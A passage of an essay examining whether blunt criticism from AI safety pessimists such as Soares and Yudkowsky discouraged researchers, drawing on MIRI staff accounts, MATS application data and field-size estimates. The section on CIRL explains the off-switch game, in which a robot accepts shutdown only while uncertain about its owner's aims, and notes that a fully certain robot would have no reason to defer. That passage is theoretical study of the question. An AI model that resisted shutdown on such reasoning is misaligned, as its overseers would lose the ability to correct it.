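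Kwa's team could not share ideas that came from Soares without his permission, because he and Yudkowsky worried that their way of thinking would spread to companies such as OpenAI and make AI more capable. The rule discouraged the team from sharing anything. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he argued that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries. Kwa wished he had heard such criticism earlier, and said he would then have left sooner. Criticism that ends someone's belief in a project can help them, so a fall in morale doesn't by itself show that the critic did harm.

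Kwa felt annoyed or angry about the year but didn't much resent Soares, who he thought had acted rationally given his own views. He later felt the argument about Soares's manner distracted from questions he cared about more, such as how secrecy slows research and how beginners can stop flailing.

### Turner's conversation with Soares

That argument grew so long that the site's moderators moved it to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*. The alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote there that a conversation with Soares had killed his excitement for engaging with MIRI's circle and "punctured" his excitement for doing alignment theory. They had met one to one, in person, on 19 July 2022, a week after Soares published his review of other people's plans. According to Turner's notes and emails, Soares kept saying he had not yet ruled out various unflattering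 explanations of Turner's reasoning. Turner had admired Soares, which made it worse, and he said he would give up a tenth of his liquid savings to erase the conversation and its effects.

Turner's account is the clearest statement by any researcher that a conversation with a pessimist critic damaged their enthusiasm for theoretical work. But he described aggression and meanness more than criticism, so we can't infer from it how a civil statement of the same doubts would have affected him. He also continued to work in alignment, and said he had spoken up mostly because he had seen friends hurt in similar ways.

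Soares did not dispute the main facts. He thought an onlooker would have seen him flustered and frustrated, raising his voice and sometimes being mean. He had expressed his regret to Turner at the time. He attributed his difficulties with Hebbar's team to despair rather than the frustration he had felt with Turner. He thought an onlooker there would have seen someone sad and pained who spoke quietly, searched for words, and seemed not to expect any of it to work.

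Soares suspected that some people are badly hurt by talking to someone who has no hope for the conversation. He thought academics usually avoid this difficulty by deceiving themselves or others about how much hope they have, or by being modest enough to find hope where he would see none. He was unwilling to do either, and mostly dealt with the problem by talking to fewer people. In his view, people with different habits of conversation had each broken rules the other thought basic, and he rejected the idea that he alone was breaking the community's norms. He apologized instead of complaining because, as the senior person, he carried more of the responsibility.

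Turner and Soares also disagreed about whether Soares had warned people what working with him might be like. After the meeting Turner wrote that he wouldn't have agreed to it if he had known what to expect, and Soares replied that he would warn people in future. Turner later found that most of Hebbar's team remembered no warning. Soares said he had taken Hebbar aside and listed the ways he might be unpleasant to work with, and had wrongly assumed that Hebbar would tell the others. Turner then withdrew his claim that Soares had warned nobody. Soares had also written a handbook on his own failings in conversation, but nobody asked for any of the alternatives it offered, and he had more success lying on the floor in a funny hat.

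A former operations contractor also complained about Soares's angry outbursts over office matters. Soares agreed that the incidents had happened, apologised, and gave context he thought was missing. These complaints concern his temper, not his opinion of anyone's research, so they are poor evidence about the effects of criticism.

MIRI later changed its arrangements. Its new research manager, Lisa Thiergart, reported in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* that Soares managed no staff. Anyone who wanted to work under him, she said, would first read accounts like these and talk to people who had. She also said that he cared deeply about his colleagues.

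### Whether the message or the manner does the damage

Several commenters defended bluntness. One said the community should give insight at least thirty times as much weight as rudeness, because exceptional people are rare and often difficult. Another would rather develop a thick skin than have rules against hurting people, because such rules could encourage everyone to take offence at views they wanted to suppress. This commenter also thought it unfair to ask blunt people to warn that they might hurt someone's feelings without asking gentle people to warn that their objections to tone might silence someone.

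A third defence is that people who have arranged their lives, including their friendships, around making progress on a problem will easily feel dismissed when someone questions whether they are making any, even if what they are told is true and useful. The commenter imagined a researcher called Tam proposing an alignment idea to another called Newt. Newt finds a flaw and says it is an instance of a general problem. Tam changes the proposal to avoid that flaw, and Newt says the general problem is still there. Tam doesn't see why there has to be a general problem, since solving the instances one by one looks like progress. Newt answers that Tam could keep adding parts until the general problem is harder to see, and asks Tam to think about that problem instead. Tam feels disrespected. The commenter thought Newt could have been more graceful but hadn't broken any reasonable rule.

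Newt's objection has the same form as Soares's complaint that many alignment plans deal with particular failures and leave out the hard part. A critic who believes this can't say so without damaging the other person's sense of progress. But the example assumes that Newt is right. If Tam is right that the flaws can be fixed one at a time, Newt has discouraged useful work, which does more harm than hurting Tam's feelings.

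Barnett is the best witness on whether Soares's manner mattered apart from the substance of his feedback, since he valued what Soares taught him but disliked how he taught it. He said in the discussion that Soares often responded as if he had been asked the stupidest version of a question, and that he himself felt rough after bad days and extremely relieved after good ones. He granted that many of the team's questions were confused, as one would expect in work meant to clear up confusion, but thought Soares could have given basically the same feedback without making anyone feel bad for asking. He would join the project again, but he wasn't convinced it had needed to be so painful.

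Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who has managed many researchers, said that leaders get less useful feedback when people are afraid to cross them. Fear therefore damages a group's judgement as well as its morale. Steinhardt said he knew very little about MIRI's internal affairs, but Kwa's account fits his warning. Kwa withheld disagreements from Soares, the person best placed to answer them, and Soares lost the chance to learn which of his arguments weren't convincing.

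Another commenter doubted that Soares's manner explained much, and thought he seemed to communicate badly because some of his ideas were wrong. That would explain why people found him unpersuasive, but not why Turner, who disagreed with plenty of people, found this conversation so much worse than the others.

### Readers of "Death with Dignity"

"Death with Dignity" is partly about morale. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving was so low that nobody could stay motivated by the hope of success. He proposed that people aim for dignity instead, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Doubling a very small chance adds about one bit, so raising it from one in a million to two in a million earns about the same credit as raising it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. This gives people a reason to keep working even if survival remains very unlikely.

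He also dismissed the work of particular colleagues. He wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time, and that Chris Olah's attempts to see inside AI models would at best produce a speculative warning that managers would ignore. But he counted Olah's work as adding dignity, because a world that had received the warning would have made more of an effort. He said he had worked hardest when the odds seemed about even, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off.

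One reader wrote that seeing the post so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", and didn't think it would make them happier or more productive. Another expected the post to demoralise and psychologically harm some people, but valued honesty enough to think it should still have been written.

Others found it motivating. One reader said that the post, along with an unworkable strategy in a report on ELK, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. They set aside four days to think about how to formalise human values, and expected to continue as a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. A second reader had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts. Both had assumed that more capable people were dealing with it, until one of the most prominent of those people expressed pessimism.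 Harsh criticism of a whole field can make outsiders less willing to defer to it, even if the field's own members defer more to the critic.

The comments are much better evidence about readers deciding whether to begin alignment work than about researchers whose projects Yudkowsky had dismissed. They also record only first reactions to an alarming post, and a reader's dismay or new resolve to work on alignment may not last.

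### People who kept their disagreements to themselves

When Yudkowsky published his list of reasons to expect catastrophe in June 2022, a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment wrote a private list of his disagreements. He mentioned it only after Christiano had published a reply, and then posted a summary underneath. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private, wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did, and urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak.

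One reader told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. The reader argued that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post saying that other people can't do original work and that their attempts are a distraction, those people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the noise or look stupid. Even people who believe they have a solution, the reader said, conclude that "they should just shut up because they're not you". The reader thought this was true of a large share of people, perhaps of everyone except established figures such as Christiano.

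The student's own explanation is better evidence, because he described himself and ranked his reasons by importance. His main reason was that turning his notes into a proper post would take a lot of effort. His second was the fear that people would treat him as a self-impressed newcomer, which worried him especially while he was changing careers. He also expected, rightly, that someone more established would write a better reply. General anxiety came next, then anger. He thought Yudkowsky's list was somewhere between unhelpful and harmful, and worried that he would sound angrier than he wanted to. About one per cent of his reasoning was that he planned to invite Yudkowsky to lecture on a course he was going to teach.

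Fear of humiliation and deference to better-known people both contributed to the silence, but neither was the main reason for it. Some of that silence may have been useful. The student acknowledged that LessWrong had a fair number of rambling posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment, and he didn't blame readers for suspecting that his would be another. The loss was small if fear mostly kept such posts off the site, but if it kept back people like him, whose objections largely matched Christiano's, it delayed a discussion that the field needed.

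A reader with no research role described a stronger effect. They said that thinking about Yudkowsky's view of the future had harmed their mental health, and that they would never post their questions or criticisms on LessWrong. They expected that even if Yudkowsky didn't respond with contempt, someone who had learned from his example would. They thought the site had become more hostile since "Death with Dignity" and held him partly responsible. Yudkowsky also suspected that people feared a reaction from others besides himself.

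Yudkowsky's manner didn't put everyone off. One commenter would have gone to him first for an opinion on a plan because he was so obviously not trying to look professional or impressive. Another advised people to treat his verdicts as claims to check, and not to care whether he thought them fools. That may be good advice for someone who is already confident, but a third commenter pointed out that most people do care. The same commenter thought that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a higher standard on LessWrong before anyone would listen.

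### Why testimony can't give a rate

We can't tell from these accounts how many researchers have lost heart because of criticism. People are most likely to write about experiences that affected them strongly, so someone who read "Death with Dignity" and returned to work unaffected had little reason to comment. Someone who gave up on alignment, meanwhile, may have stopped reading LessWrong. Missing the first group makes the damage look more common than it was, missing the second makes it look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

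Complaints also come in clusters. The former contractor had kept quiet about MIRI for more than five years and spoke only after Turner did. Without Turner's comment, an observer would have counted fewer unhappy people, even though the actual number was the same.

The most complete set of accounts comes from Hebbar's team, where four of the six members described the year to Bird Concept and colleagues. Kwa was mostly dissatisfied, Barnett had mixed feelings, and Gillen and Hebbar were glad of the mentoring. Turner talked to a range of current and former MIRI employees and noted in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* that a non-trivial fraction had had basically fine interactions with Soares, but he didn't say how many people he had asked. Both groups were unusual because their members had chosen to work at or near the most pessimistic organisation in the field.

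A survey could do better only if it reached people who had left the field, because a survey of current researchers leaves out those whom criticism drove away. It would have to start from something like lists of past training programme participants or old grant recipients. Asking researchers whether they expect present methods to make advanced AI safe would measure their opinion of the problem rather than their morale. Yudkowsky would answer no whatever his mood, and a researcher can be pessimistic about the outcome and still enjoy the work. It would be more informative to ask whether a colleague's criticism had led them to drop an idea in the past year, whether they had come to agree with the criticism, and whether they had told anyone about the idea before dropping it.

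## Whether criticism changed who joined and what they worked on

Harsh criticism did not stop people from joining AI safety. Between 2022 and 2025, while pessimist critics published many of their best-known attacks, the number of people doing technical safety research roughly doubled. It is much harder to say whether the field would have grown faster without the criticism, or whether the criticism changed what the people who joined worked on.

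### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work in 2025 and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author's yearly charts of technical work show slow growth from 2010 until about 2020 and rapid growth from then to 2025. Of the 70 technical organisations on the 2025 list, 25 date from 2021 or earlier.

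The author found organisations for the list through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each one's staff from its website. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this method misses many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. The list also shows 10 people at the Berkeley center, where the researcher counted about 18. Other errors inflate the total. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. The totals are therefore rough, but only far larger errors could turn the growth into a decline.

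Adding up the entries by type of work gives an approximate picture of what technical researchers were doing in 2025:

| Type of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 200 |
| Interpretability | 120 |
| Testing what AI systems can and will do | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 80 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Everything else | 100 |

The list puts each organisation under a single type, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has Marks's scalable oversight team. Some theoretical work also appears under other headings. Even so, the kind of research the pessimist critics favoured most employed only about one technical researcher in eighty.

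Applications to training programmes show how many people want to join. The best records come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it had 31 fellows. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports 63 fellows in the fifth programme. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025 and planned 120 for summer 2026, its largest programme so far. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of the 2026 applications, reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers.

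| Programme | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 95 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | no figure | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,300 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 |

The applicant figures for 2022 and 2025 are inferred by dividing the number of fellows by the acceptance rate. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author helps to run MATS, gives acceptance rates of 33 per cent for 2022 and 4.3 per cent for 2025. The figures may be somewhat off because not everyone accepts an offer, but applications clearly rose about twentyfold in four years.

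About 26 per cent of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so there were fewer new people than the application totals suggest. MATS has also added an autumn programme, and some people may have waited for it, so the small drop in applications between the last two summers doesn't show that interest has peaked.

### What the growth can't show

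Criticism's effect on recruitment is the difference between how many people joined and how many would have joined without it. Nobody can observe the second number. If 750 people would have been doing technical research by 2025 had critics been gentler, then criticism left the field with 150 fewer researchers, even though the field doubled in size. Criticism could also have increased recruitment, since some readers of "Death with Dignity" decided to work on alignment because the post convinced them that nobody else had the problem under control.

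We can learn almost nothing about the effect of criticism by comparing the field's growth with an earlier forecast. The 2022 estimate came with a growth model that predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, and the later count was 620, or 136 more. But the model didn't account for the attention that ChatGPT would bring, and the later count may have covered more organisations.

The timing makes a simple before-and-after comparison useless. Yudkowsky and Soares published their harshest posts between April and July 2022. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its largest sources of money. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies then hired many more safety researchers, and governments created AI safety institutes, including Britain's, which had 50 technical staff according to the 2025 list. Any of these events could have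 affected recruitment more than the posts did.

The field also has far more applicants than places. MATS made offers to fewer than 6 per cent of its applicants in 2026, so it could still have filled every place if criticism had put off half of them. Losing applicants would have changed who got in more than how many. That would matter if the people put off were better than those who took their places, for example because thoughtful people take criticism more seriously, but it would matter less if most of them would have been turned down anyway.

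MATS can't easily tell which of these is closer to the truth. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, the applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings. If a programme that has interviewed and taught people can't reliably pick out the best from their applications, nobody can tell how good the people who never applied would have been.

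Organisations report a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise others, which limits how many juniors they can take on. Losing one of these researchers could therefore harm the field more than losing a hundred applicants. For that reason, the detailed accounts of senior researchers losing enthusiasm are important even though there are few of them. Most of those researchers stayed in AI safety, however.

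### Whether the newcomers are any good

Some internal criticism was meant to slow recruitment. An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered three versions of the complaint: that training programmes were producing more researchers than there were jobs, that some of them would end up making AI more capable, and that too many newcomers were naive or too willing to defer to others. Kidd, who works at MATS, thought these were real concerns.

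*AI safety undervalues founders* claims that funders sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, and presents the memo as part of the same reluctance to grow. If funders were following the memo's advice, criticism reduced recruitment through grant decisions rather than by discouraging people. The memo's supporters would count that as a success. The claim about funders comes from someone who builds training programmes and discloses this as a conflict of interest.

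In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that the quality of the typical MATS fellow had fallen with each of the last few cohorts, and that half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. The author replied that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen. He thought the critic was noticing a shift from theoretical to experimental research, with fellows now spending more time running experiments and less time reading about strategy.

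The later analysis doesn't support either of them very well. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to early 2026. But ratings are a poor test of the critic's complaint, because he believed that mentors had changed too and increasingly wanted people who could run machine learning experiments. A mentor who doesn't care about strategy won't mark a fellow down for ignoring it. So MATS may have kept its standards as mentors judge them while losing what the critic valued, and it isn't clear that criticism had much to do with either.

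### A comparison that would help

A better test would compare people who had probably read a criticism with similar people who probably hadn't. Wentworth claimed that most newcomers arrived through student clubs. A reply from MATS's side listed student groups sixth among the main routes, after personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Applicants who came through LessWrong after December 2024 are much more likely to have seen Wentworth's postmortem than those who came through X.

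MATS could test whether the postmortem affected applicants' research interests by sorting past applicants by how they came to the program and what kind of research they asked to do. Company hiring and new AI models should affect applicants from LessWrong and X alike. If interest in theory rose after December 2024 among applicants from LessWrong but not among those from X, the postmortem would be a plausible cause. If interest changed similarly in both groups, the postmortem probably had little effect. MATS has application data only from summer 2024 onwards, so it could not run the same comparison for the attacks of 2022.

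It would still miss people who were too discouraged to apply. The two groups could diverge for other reasons, since LessWrong readers also see more of the replies to each criticism and more news about theoretical research.

### Whether MIRI drove people away from theory

The critics' own research programme may have lost the most. In his postmortem, Wentworth blamed incentives for the popularity of easy problems. A theorist whom MIRI had once supported replied that Wentworth had left out MIRI's part in this. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", in the theorist's words, many people concluded that any similar research was doomed. MIRI's pessimism also gave them a reason to dismiss its view. If MIRI was right, humanity was finished whatever they worked on, so they might as well assume MIRI was wrong and do something else.

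The theorist respected MIRI and thought it had made important progress, but also thought it had engaged too little with earlier research, had been badly organised, and had missed an opportunity to do more for the field. By the theorist's account, outsiders judged the whole subject by one organisation's failure.

The 2025 list fits part of this story. It has ten people for MIRI's agent foundations work, which ended in 2024, and eight people across the three groups that remain. So most of the visible decline in agent foundations comes from MIRI closing its own research group. The list dates two of the remaining groups to 2022 and 2023, when MIRI's pessimism was already well known, so that pessimism didn't deter everyone. But agent foundations shrank while the rest of technical research doubled, and the theorist's explanation could account for some of that gap.

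Newcomers still seem interested in theory. In the 2026 applications, 687 people, or 31 per cent, ticked it as one of their interests, against 1,683 who ticked experimental research. That is a high share for work that supposedly looks hopeless. But ticking a box takes no commitment, and "theory" covers more than agent foundations. There are no comparable figures from before MIRI changed direction, so the share may once have been higher.

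According to MATS, about 5 per cent of the applicants who ticked theory received an offer, compared with 6 per cent of those who ticked experimental work. Since people could tick both, some of the 36 successful theory applicants may have gone to experimental projects. Theory applicants did worst at the last step. Mentors ranked 75 of them as worth taking, but fewer than half of those received an offer, compared with nearly three-quarters of the ranked experimental applicants.

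This suggests a shortage of mentors and places. MIRI was among the organisations that supplied mentors to MATS in summer 2022. MATS once accepted every prospective mentor, but it has since become much more selective and accepted about 27 per cent for a recent programme. *MATS mentor selection* lists only one person who worked on agent foundations among the advisers who rated prospective mentors. One critic accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Many of the remaining mentors would reject that description, but both sides agree that there has been a shift towards experimental research. A reader of Wentworth's postmortem said that BlueDot, which runs a well-known introductory course on AI safety, had also dropped its module on agent foundations.

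A comment on the same postmortem by a physics doctoral student shows how this looks to a newcomer. The student believed that AI was likely to kill everyone, had a record of learning unfamiliar technical subjects, and was willing to be a theorist's underpaid assistant. The only opening the student knew of was MATS, which seemed likely to lead to the streetlit research that Wentworth had just condemned. Some commenters recommended MATS anyway, for its mentors and the chance to hear arguments about different kinds of research. Another warned that it would use up energy and hope that could go into real work, and would put the student under pressure to produce the usual kind of project. Wentworth had wanted to attract people like this student, but his criticism made the main way into the field look less attractive, and he could offer few alternatives.

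Theory also had problems that MIRI's pessimism didn't cause. Once capable language models existed, researchers could test ideas on them and publish within months, while the theorists had little to show for years of work. One opponent told Wentworth that alignment research had become grounded in reality only when people began experimenting on real models, and that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to do it. Someone persuaded by that would have left theory regardless of what MIRI said about its prospects. So the theorist's claim is plausible as a partial explanation. MIRI's withdrawal removed ten jobs, some mentors and the best-known example of a career in agent foundations, and these direct losses are easier to demonstrate than any general discouragement.

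### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI's change of direction is the largest that people associate with these disputes. Outsiders had been telling MIRI since at least 2016 that its research was unlikely to work. Open Philanthropy said so when it gave MIRI its first grant. MIRI carried on, and in 2017 it began a new line of research, most of which it kept secret. At the end of 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed, saying that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

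MIRI took three more years to settle on an alternative. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It no longer expected anyone's alignment research to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. It had also found officials and the public much more willing to listen since ChatGPT appeared.

The order of events suggests that MIRI's own results mattered more than criticism. MIRI had ignored similar doubts for years, and changed course only after its researchers had lost confidence and the public had become interested. Hearing for years that the agenda was unpromising may still have made it easier to recognise failure, but MIRI didn't give this as a reason for changing course.

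The change wasn't what most of those critics had asked for, either. People who thought agent foundations was too abstract generally wanted MIRI to do experiments, or at least to connect its theory to real systems. MIRI instead concluded that neither theoretical nor experimental research would be ready soon enough. It had applied the same pessimism to its own work as to its colleagues', and agent foundations lost its main employer as a result.

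### Interpretability at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, shows more clearly how results can change a research programme. Much of the team's work had used sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside an AI model into thousands of separate features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice.

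In early 2025 the team tested whether this helped with the practical task of detecting user requests meant to cause harm. They compared classifiers built on the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns to detect harmful requests directly from the model's activity. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request not in its training data. In March the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

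By the end of the year the team had gone further and largely given up trying to work out everything a network does. It began to choose problems that seemed likely to matter for AGI safety, and to judge each method by whether it helped on a task with a measurable result. The team was disappointed by how little the more ambitious work had achieved, including its own. Meanwhile, AI models had become capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, which gave interpretability researchers more practical problems to work on.

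Segerie's 2023 attack on the arguments for interpretability raised similar doubts well before the team changed course. He deserves credit for that, but it doesn't show that his post caused the change. The team had a more direct reason, because a simple method had beaten autoencoders, its favourite tool. If the autoencoders had won, it is hard to believe that a two-year-old post would have persuaded the team to drop them.

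Criticism could have had an effect earlier, by making the team more willing to run such a demanding test. Researchers who like a tool can easily keep showing what it finds without asking whether a simpler method would work as well. Interpretability's many sceptics, some of them inside the field, had been asking that question for years. To find out whether they influenced the test, someone would have to ask the people who planned it and preferably check their notes from the time.

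The pessimist critics had reason for mixed feelings. Soares had complained in 2022 that interpretability researchers weren't aiming high enough. Wentworth, who dismissed most prosaic safety research, made an exception for interpretability in a discussion of his postmortem, and said the field might be on course to handle the core problems if humanity had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. Google DeepMind's team moved away from the long-term ambition that had earned this praise and towards tasks on which it could measure progress. By Wentworth's standards, that looks a lot like choosing easier problems over the ones that matter most, though the team would say it had stopped spending years on a method that didn't work.

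### Individuals who changed plans

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes its writer's switch, in October 2025, from alignment research to work on an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. The writer had spent three and a half years on alignment research outside the prosaic approach. They had made their own attempt at the alignment problem and repeatedly looked for ways to do better, but now thought that progress took a special kind of genius. They said they were leaving because "there's not enough time left".

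As far as the post shows, nobody had told the writer that their research was worthless, and they still thought that kind of work needed doing. Pessimist critics may have influenced them all the same. The critics' central message is that alignment is extremely hard and that present researchers are missing obvious problems. The writer had clearly absorbed this message, but it led them to leave technical research altogether. A second participant in the discussion had also set technical questions aside to work on international coordination, and expected to return to them once people had done the obvious things to alert the world.

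MIRI made the same move, and Peter Barnett was considering it after a year of learning how Soares saw the problem. In each case, accepting the pessimist view weakened the reasons for doing any technical research, including the kind the pessimists favoured. These cases are probably the strongest evidence that criticism redirected people's work, but there are too few to show how common this is.

The field's overall numbers are compatible with the idea that disappointed researchers moved into non-technical work, which grew about fivefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical work doubled. But much of that growth had nothing to do with them, because governments would have hired policy staff after ChatGPT even if alignment researchers had been optimistic. The European Union's AI Office and the British and American government institutes account for about 85 of the non-technical jobs on the 2025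 list. Advocacy groups founded in 2023 or later, including MIRI's new operation, account for fewer than 50.

People who leave a job at an AI company often get credit for acting on principle, but Ngo has discouraged readers from giving him much. He said he left OpenAI mainly because the company had dissolved the team he worked with. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige. Someone who knew only his later posts might easily have assumed that he left OpenAI because of his criticisms of it.

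Criticism may still change what some of its current targets work on. Marks told Ngo that he was interested in the rest of Ngo's series partly to help him decide whether to change his own work. But the evidence most likely to change his mind is the comparison of harms and benefits he wanted, and Ngo had declined to make it and doesn't intend to.

Critics who have places to offer can influence more directly who joins and what they work on. One MATS mentor, who thought most fellows' projects were too shallow, chose people for his latest group who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling they had to produce anything. He didn't yet know how it would turn out. An applicant with no technical training said they had looked for just this kind of place and hadn't found one. The mentor can redirect only a few people this way, but the cause of any change in their work will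 be clear.

### What restraint cost Kulveit's group

Jan Kulveit has described what happened when his group, Alignment of Complex Systems in Prague, took seriously the worry that safety research speeds up AI. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work through a problem, as a person would on paper. They also discussed the software that developers could build around a model to make it more useful, why models were bad at long tasks on their own, and how to make them better at such tasks.

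Kulveit thought these were obvious ways to make AI more capable, so the group published none of them and worked instead on theories of agents made up of other agents. He believes that if the group had pursued the unpublished ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 list shows five people in the group. Its funding has increased since the start of 2026, and he says the group is now growing reasonably fast.

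His account is evidence more about incentives than about criticism. It doesn't show that restraint caused the group's difficulties, because small theoretical groups had trouble finding money whether or not they withheld anything. The group did have some funding, and a reader who looked up its grants put the total at around two million dollars. Other people thought of the same improvements, and AI companies built them. The group's silence may therefore have delayed the improvements only slightly, if at all, and the group gave up whatever credit it might have had for being early.

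Kulveit doesn't think the recent growth changes his argument that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Several participants tried to find a remedy. One suggested that researchers could publish a coded fingerprint of a dangerous idea, then reveal the idea once someone else had made it public, to prove they had it first. Another had considered this and decided against it, because proving you had a good version of an idea means writing it up properly and perhaps running experiments, which is a lot of work for something you have decided not to use. The reader who had looked up the grants agreed that anyone can claim to have held back, and thought it might be easier to take credit away from people whose work does harm.

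Ngo answered that communities that do reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small and exclude people who can't make the sacrifice. For now, someone who accepts the criticism that their work speeds up AI can still lose staff and funding by acting on it, and the critics seldom have money or jobs to offer in return.

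## Working with machine learning researchers outside the community

More than ten thousand people attend NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, many times the number who work on technical AI safety. Many people who could help with safety already have careers in universities or company research groups and will never apply to a training programme. If they know the field mainly for people telling each other that their work is worthless, they may stay out of it.

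### The dispute over CIRL

In about 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wrote on Twitter that LessWrong's alignment community seemed "intentionally designed" to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, and they argued in public over five days. (The date comes from remarks in the exchange. One participant mentioned the two years or so since GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023, and Hadfield-Menell was looking back roughly a decade to a paper from 2016.)

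That paper introduced Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or CIRL, which he had developed as a doctoral student with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and others. In CIRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has to infer this from what the person does. A related paper is about when such a robot would let someone switch it off. For example, a robot might be considering an action that it thinks is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose them 8. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off whenever the action would do harm, the average is 5, because the owner gains 10 half the time and otherwise loses nothing. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. But if it is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains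 nothing by waiting.

The usual objection on LessWrong starts from that last case. A very capable robot might learn everything it could within its model of its owner. It would then have no uncertainty left and no reason to defer, even if the model was wrong.

Hadfield-Menell agreed with the objection. He had meant CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely, and had never thought it solved alignment. Yet for ten years, he said, people from the community came to his lab and approached him at conferences to convince him that it didn't. He could usually bring them round in person, but it was hard to get them out of an adversarial frame of mind. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have a similar experience.

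Habryka denied that anyone had dismissed CIRL. He counted more than a hundred posts about it on LessWrong and at least five hundred comments, and he had spent over fifty hours on it himself. If anything, he thought some very good researchers had spent too much time on it. He said people had been answering Russell, who had a much larger audience and had presented CIRL as a solution to large parts of the alignment problem. Habryka also searched the site and found no comment in which Hadfield-Menell had corrected anyone.

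Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Russell's research centre, is the most useful witness, because he knew both groups and found fault with both. He confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had been explaining CIRL as a framework since about 2017. He guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter hadn't read the paper, and he thought MIRI had treated Hadfield-Menell's work rather uncharitably. But he also remembered papers from the centre itself that used CIRL as an algorithm, and academic reviewers who harshly criticised a paper about the framework because they expected an algorithm. His account contradicts Hadfield-Menell's claim that academics universally understood the idea. Chan regretted that nobody had spent the 25 hours or so it might have taken to show LessWrong readers what CIRL was for, by using it to analyse a method they already cared about.

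Habryka was right about the main facts. The site had discussed CIRL at length, and Hadfield-Menell had never posted there. Habryka was less accurate in saying that Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL was written down almost nowhere, since Rohin Shah had explained in a series of posts that CIRL was not a blueprint for a safe system. There is also some evidence that critics misread the papers and weren't only reacting to Russell. A 2018 workshop paper that Hadfield-Menell cited proposed to allow for robots with a wrong model of human preferences, as if his earlier work had not. A 2017 paper he wrote with Smitha Milli had already analysed that problem.

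Part of the quarrel was about how to judge research. Hadfield-Menell thought readers should judge a paper by its own claims. If a company's publicity department announces that a method solves alignment, they should criticise the announcement and still take the method seriously. Habryka said he would use everything he knew, including an author's talks, popular books and reputation. If someone published a paper on self-driving cars and also wrote a blog post urging people to put the algorithm on the road, he argued, anyone would want to discuss both. Both approaches were reasonable. The problem was that Russell had made the broad claims, and his student, who was easier to find, had to answer for them.

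Near the end, Habryka wrote a long summary that made some concessions. Another former member of Russell's centre had just shown him something in the work on off-switches that he had missed in all those hours. He now thought it was sad that Hadfield-Menell's intended use of CIRL had received little attention, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell didn't read the summary, because it opened by disputing how common his academic norms were, which he had said he didn't want to argue about. Habryka replied with an insult. Earlier, when another participant politely said he wouldn't fund more work on CIRL, Hadfield-Menell had told him he wasn't a serious person.

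### Whether the criticism kept anyone away

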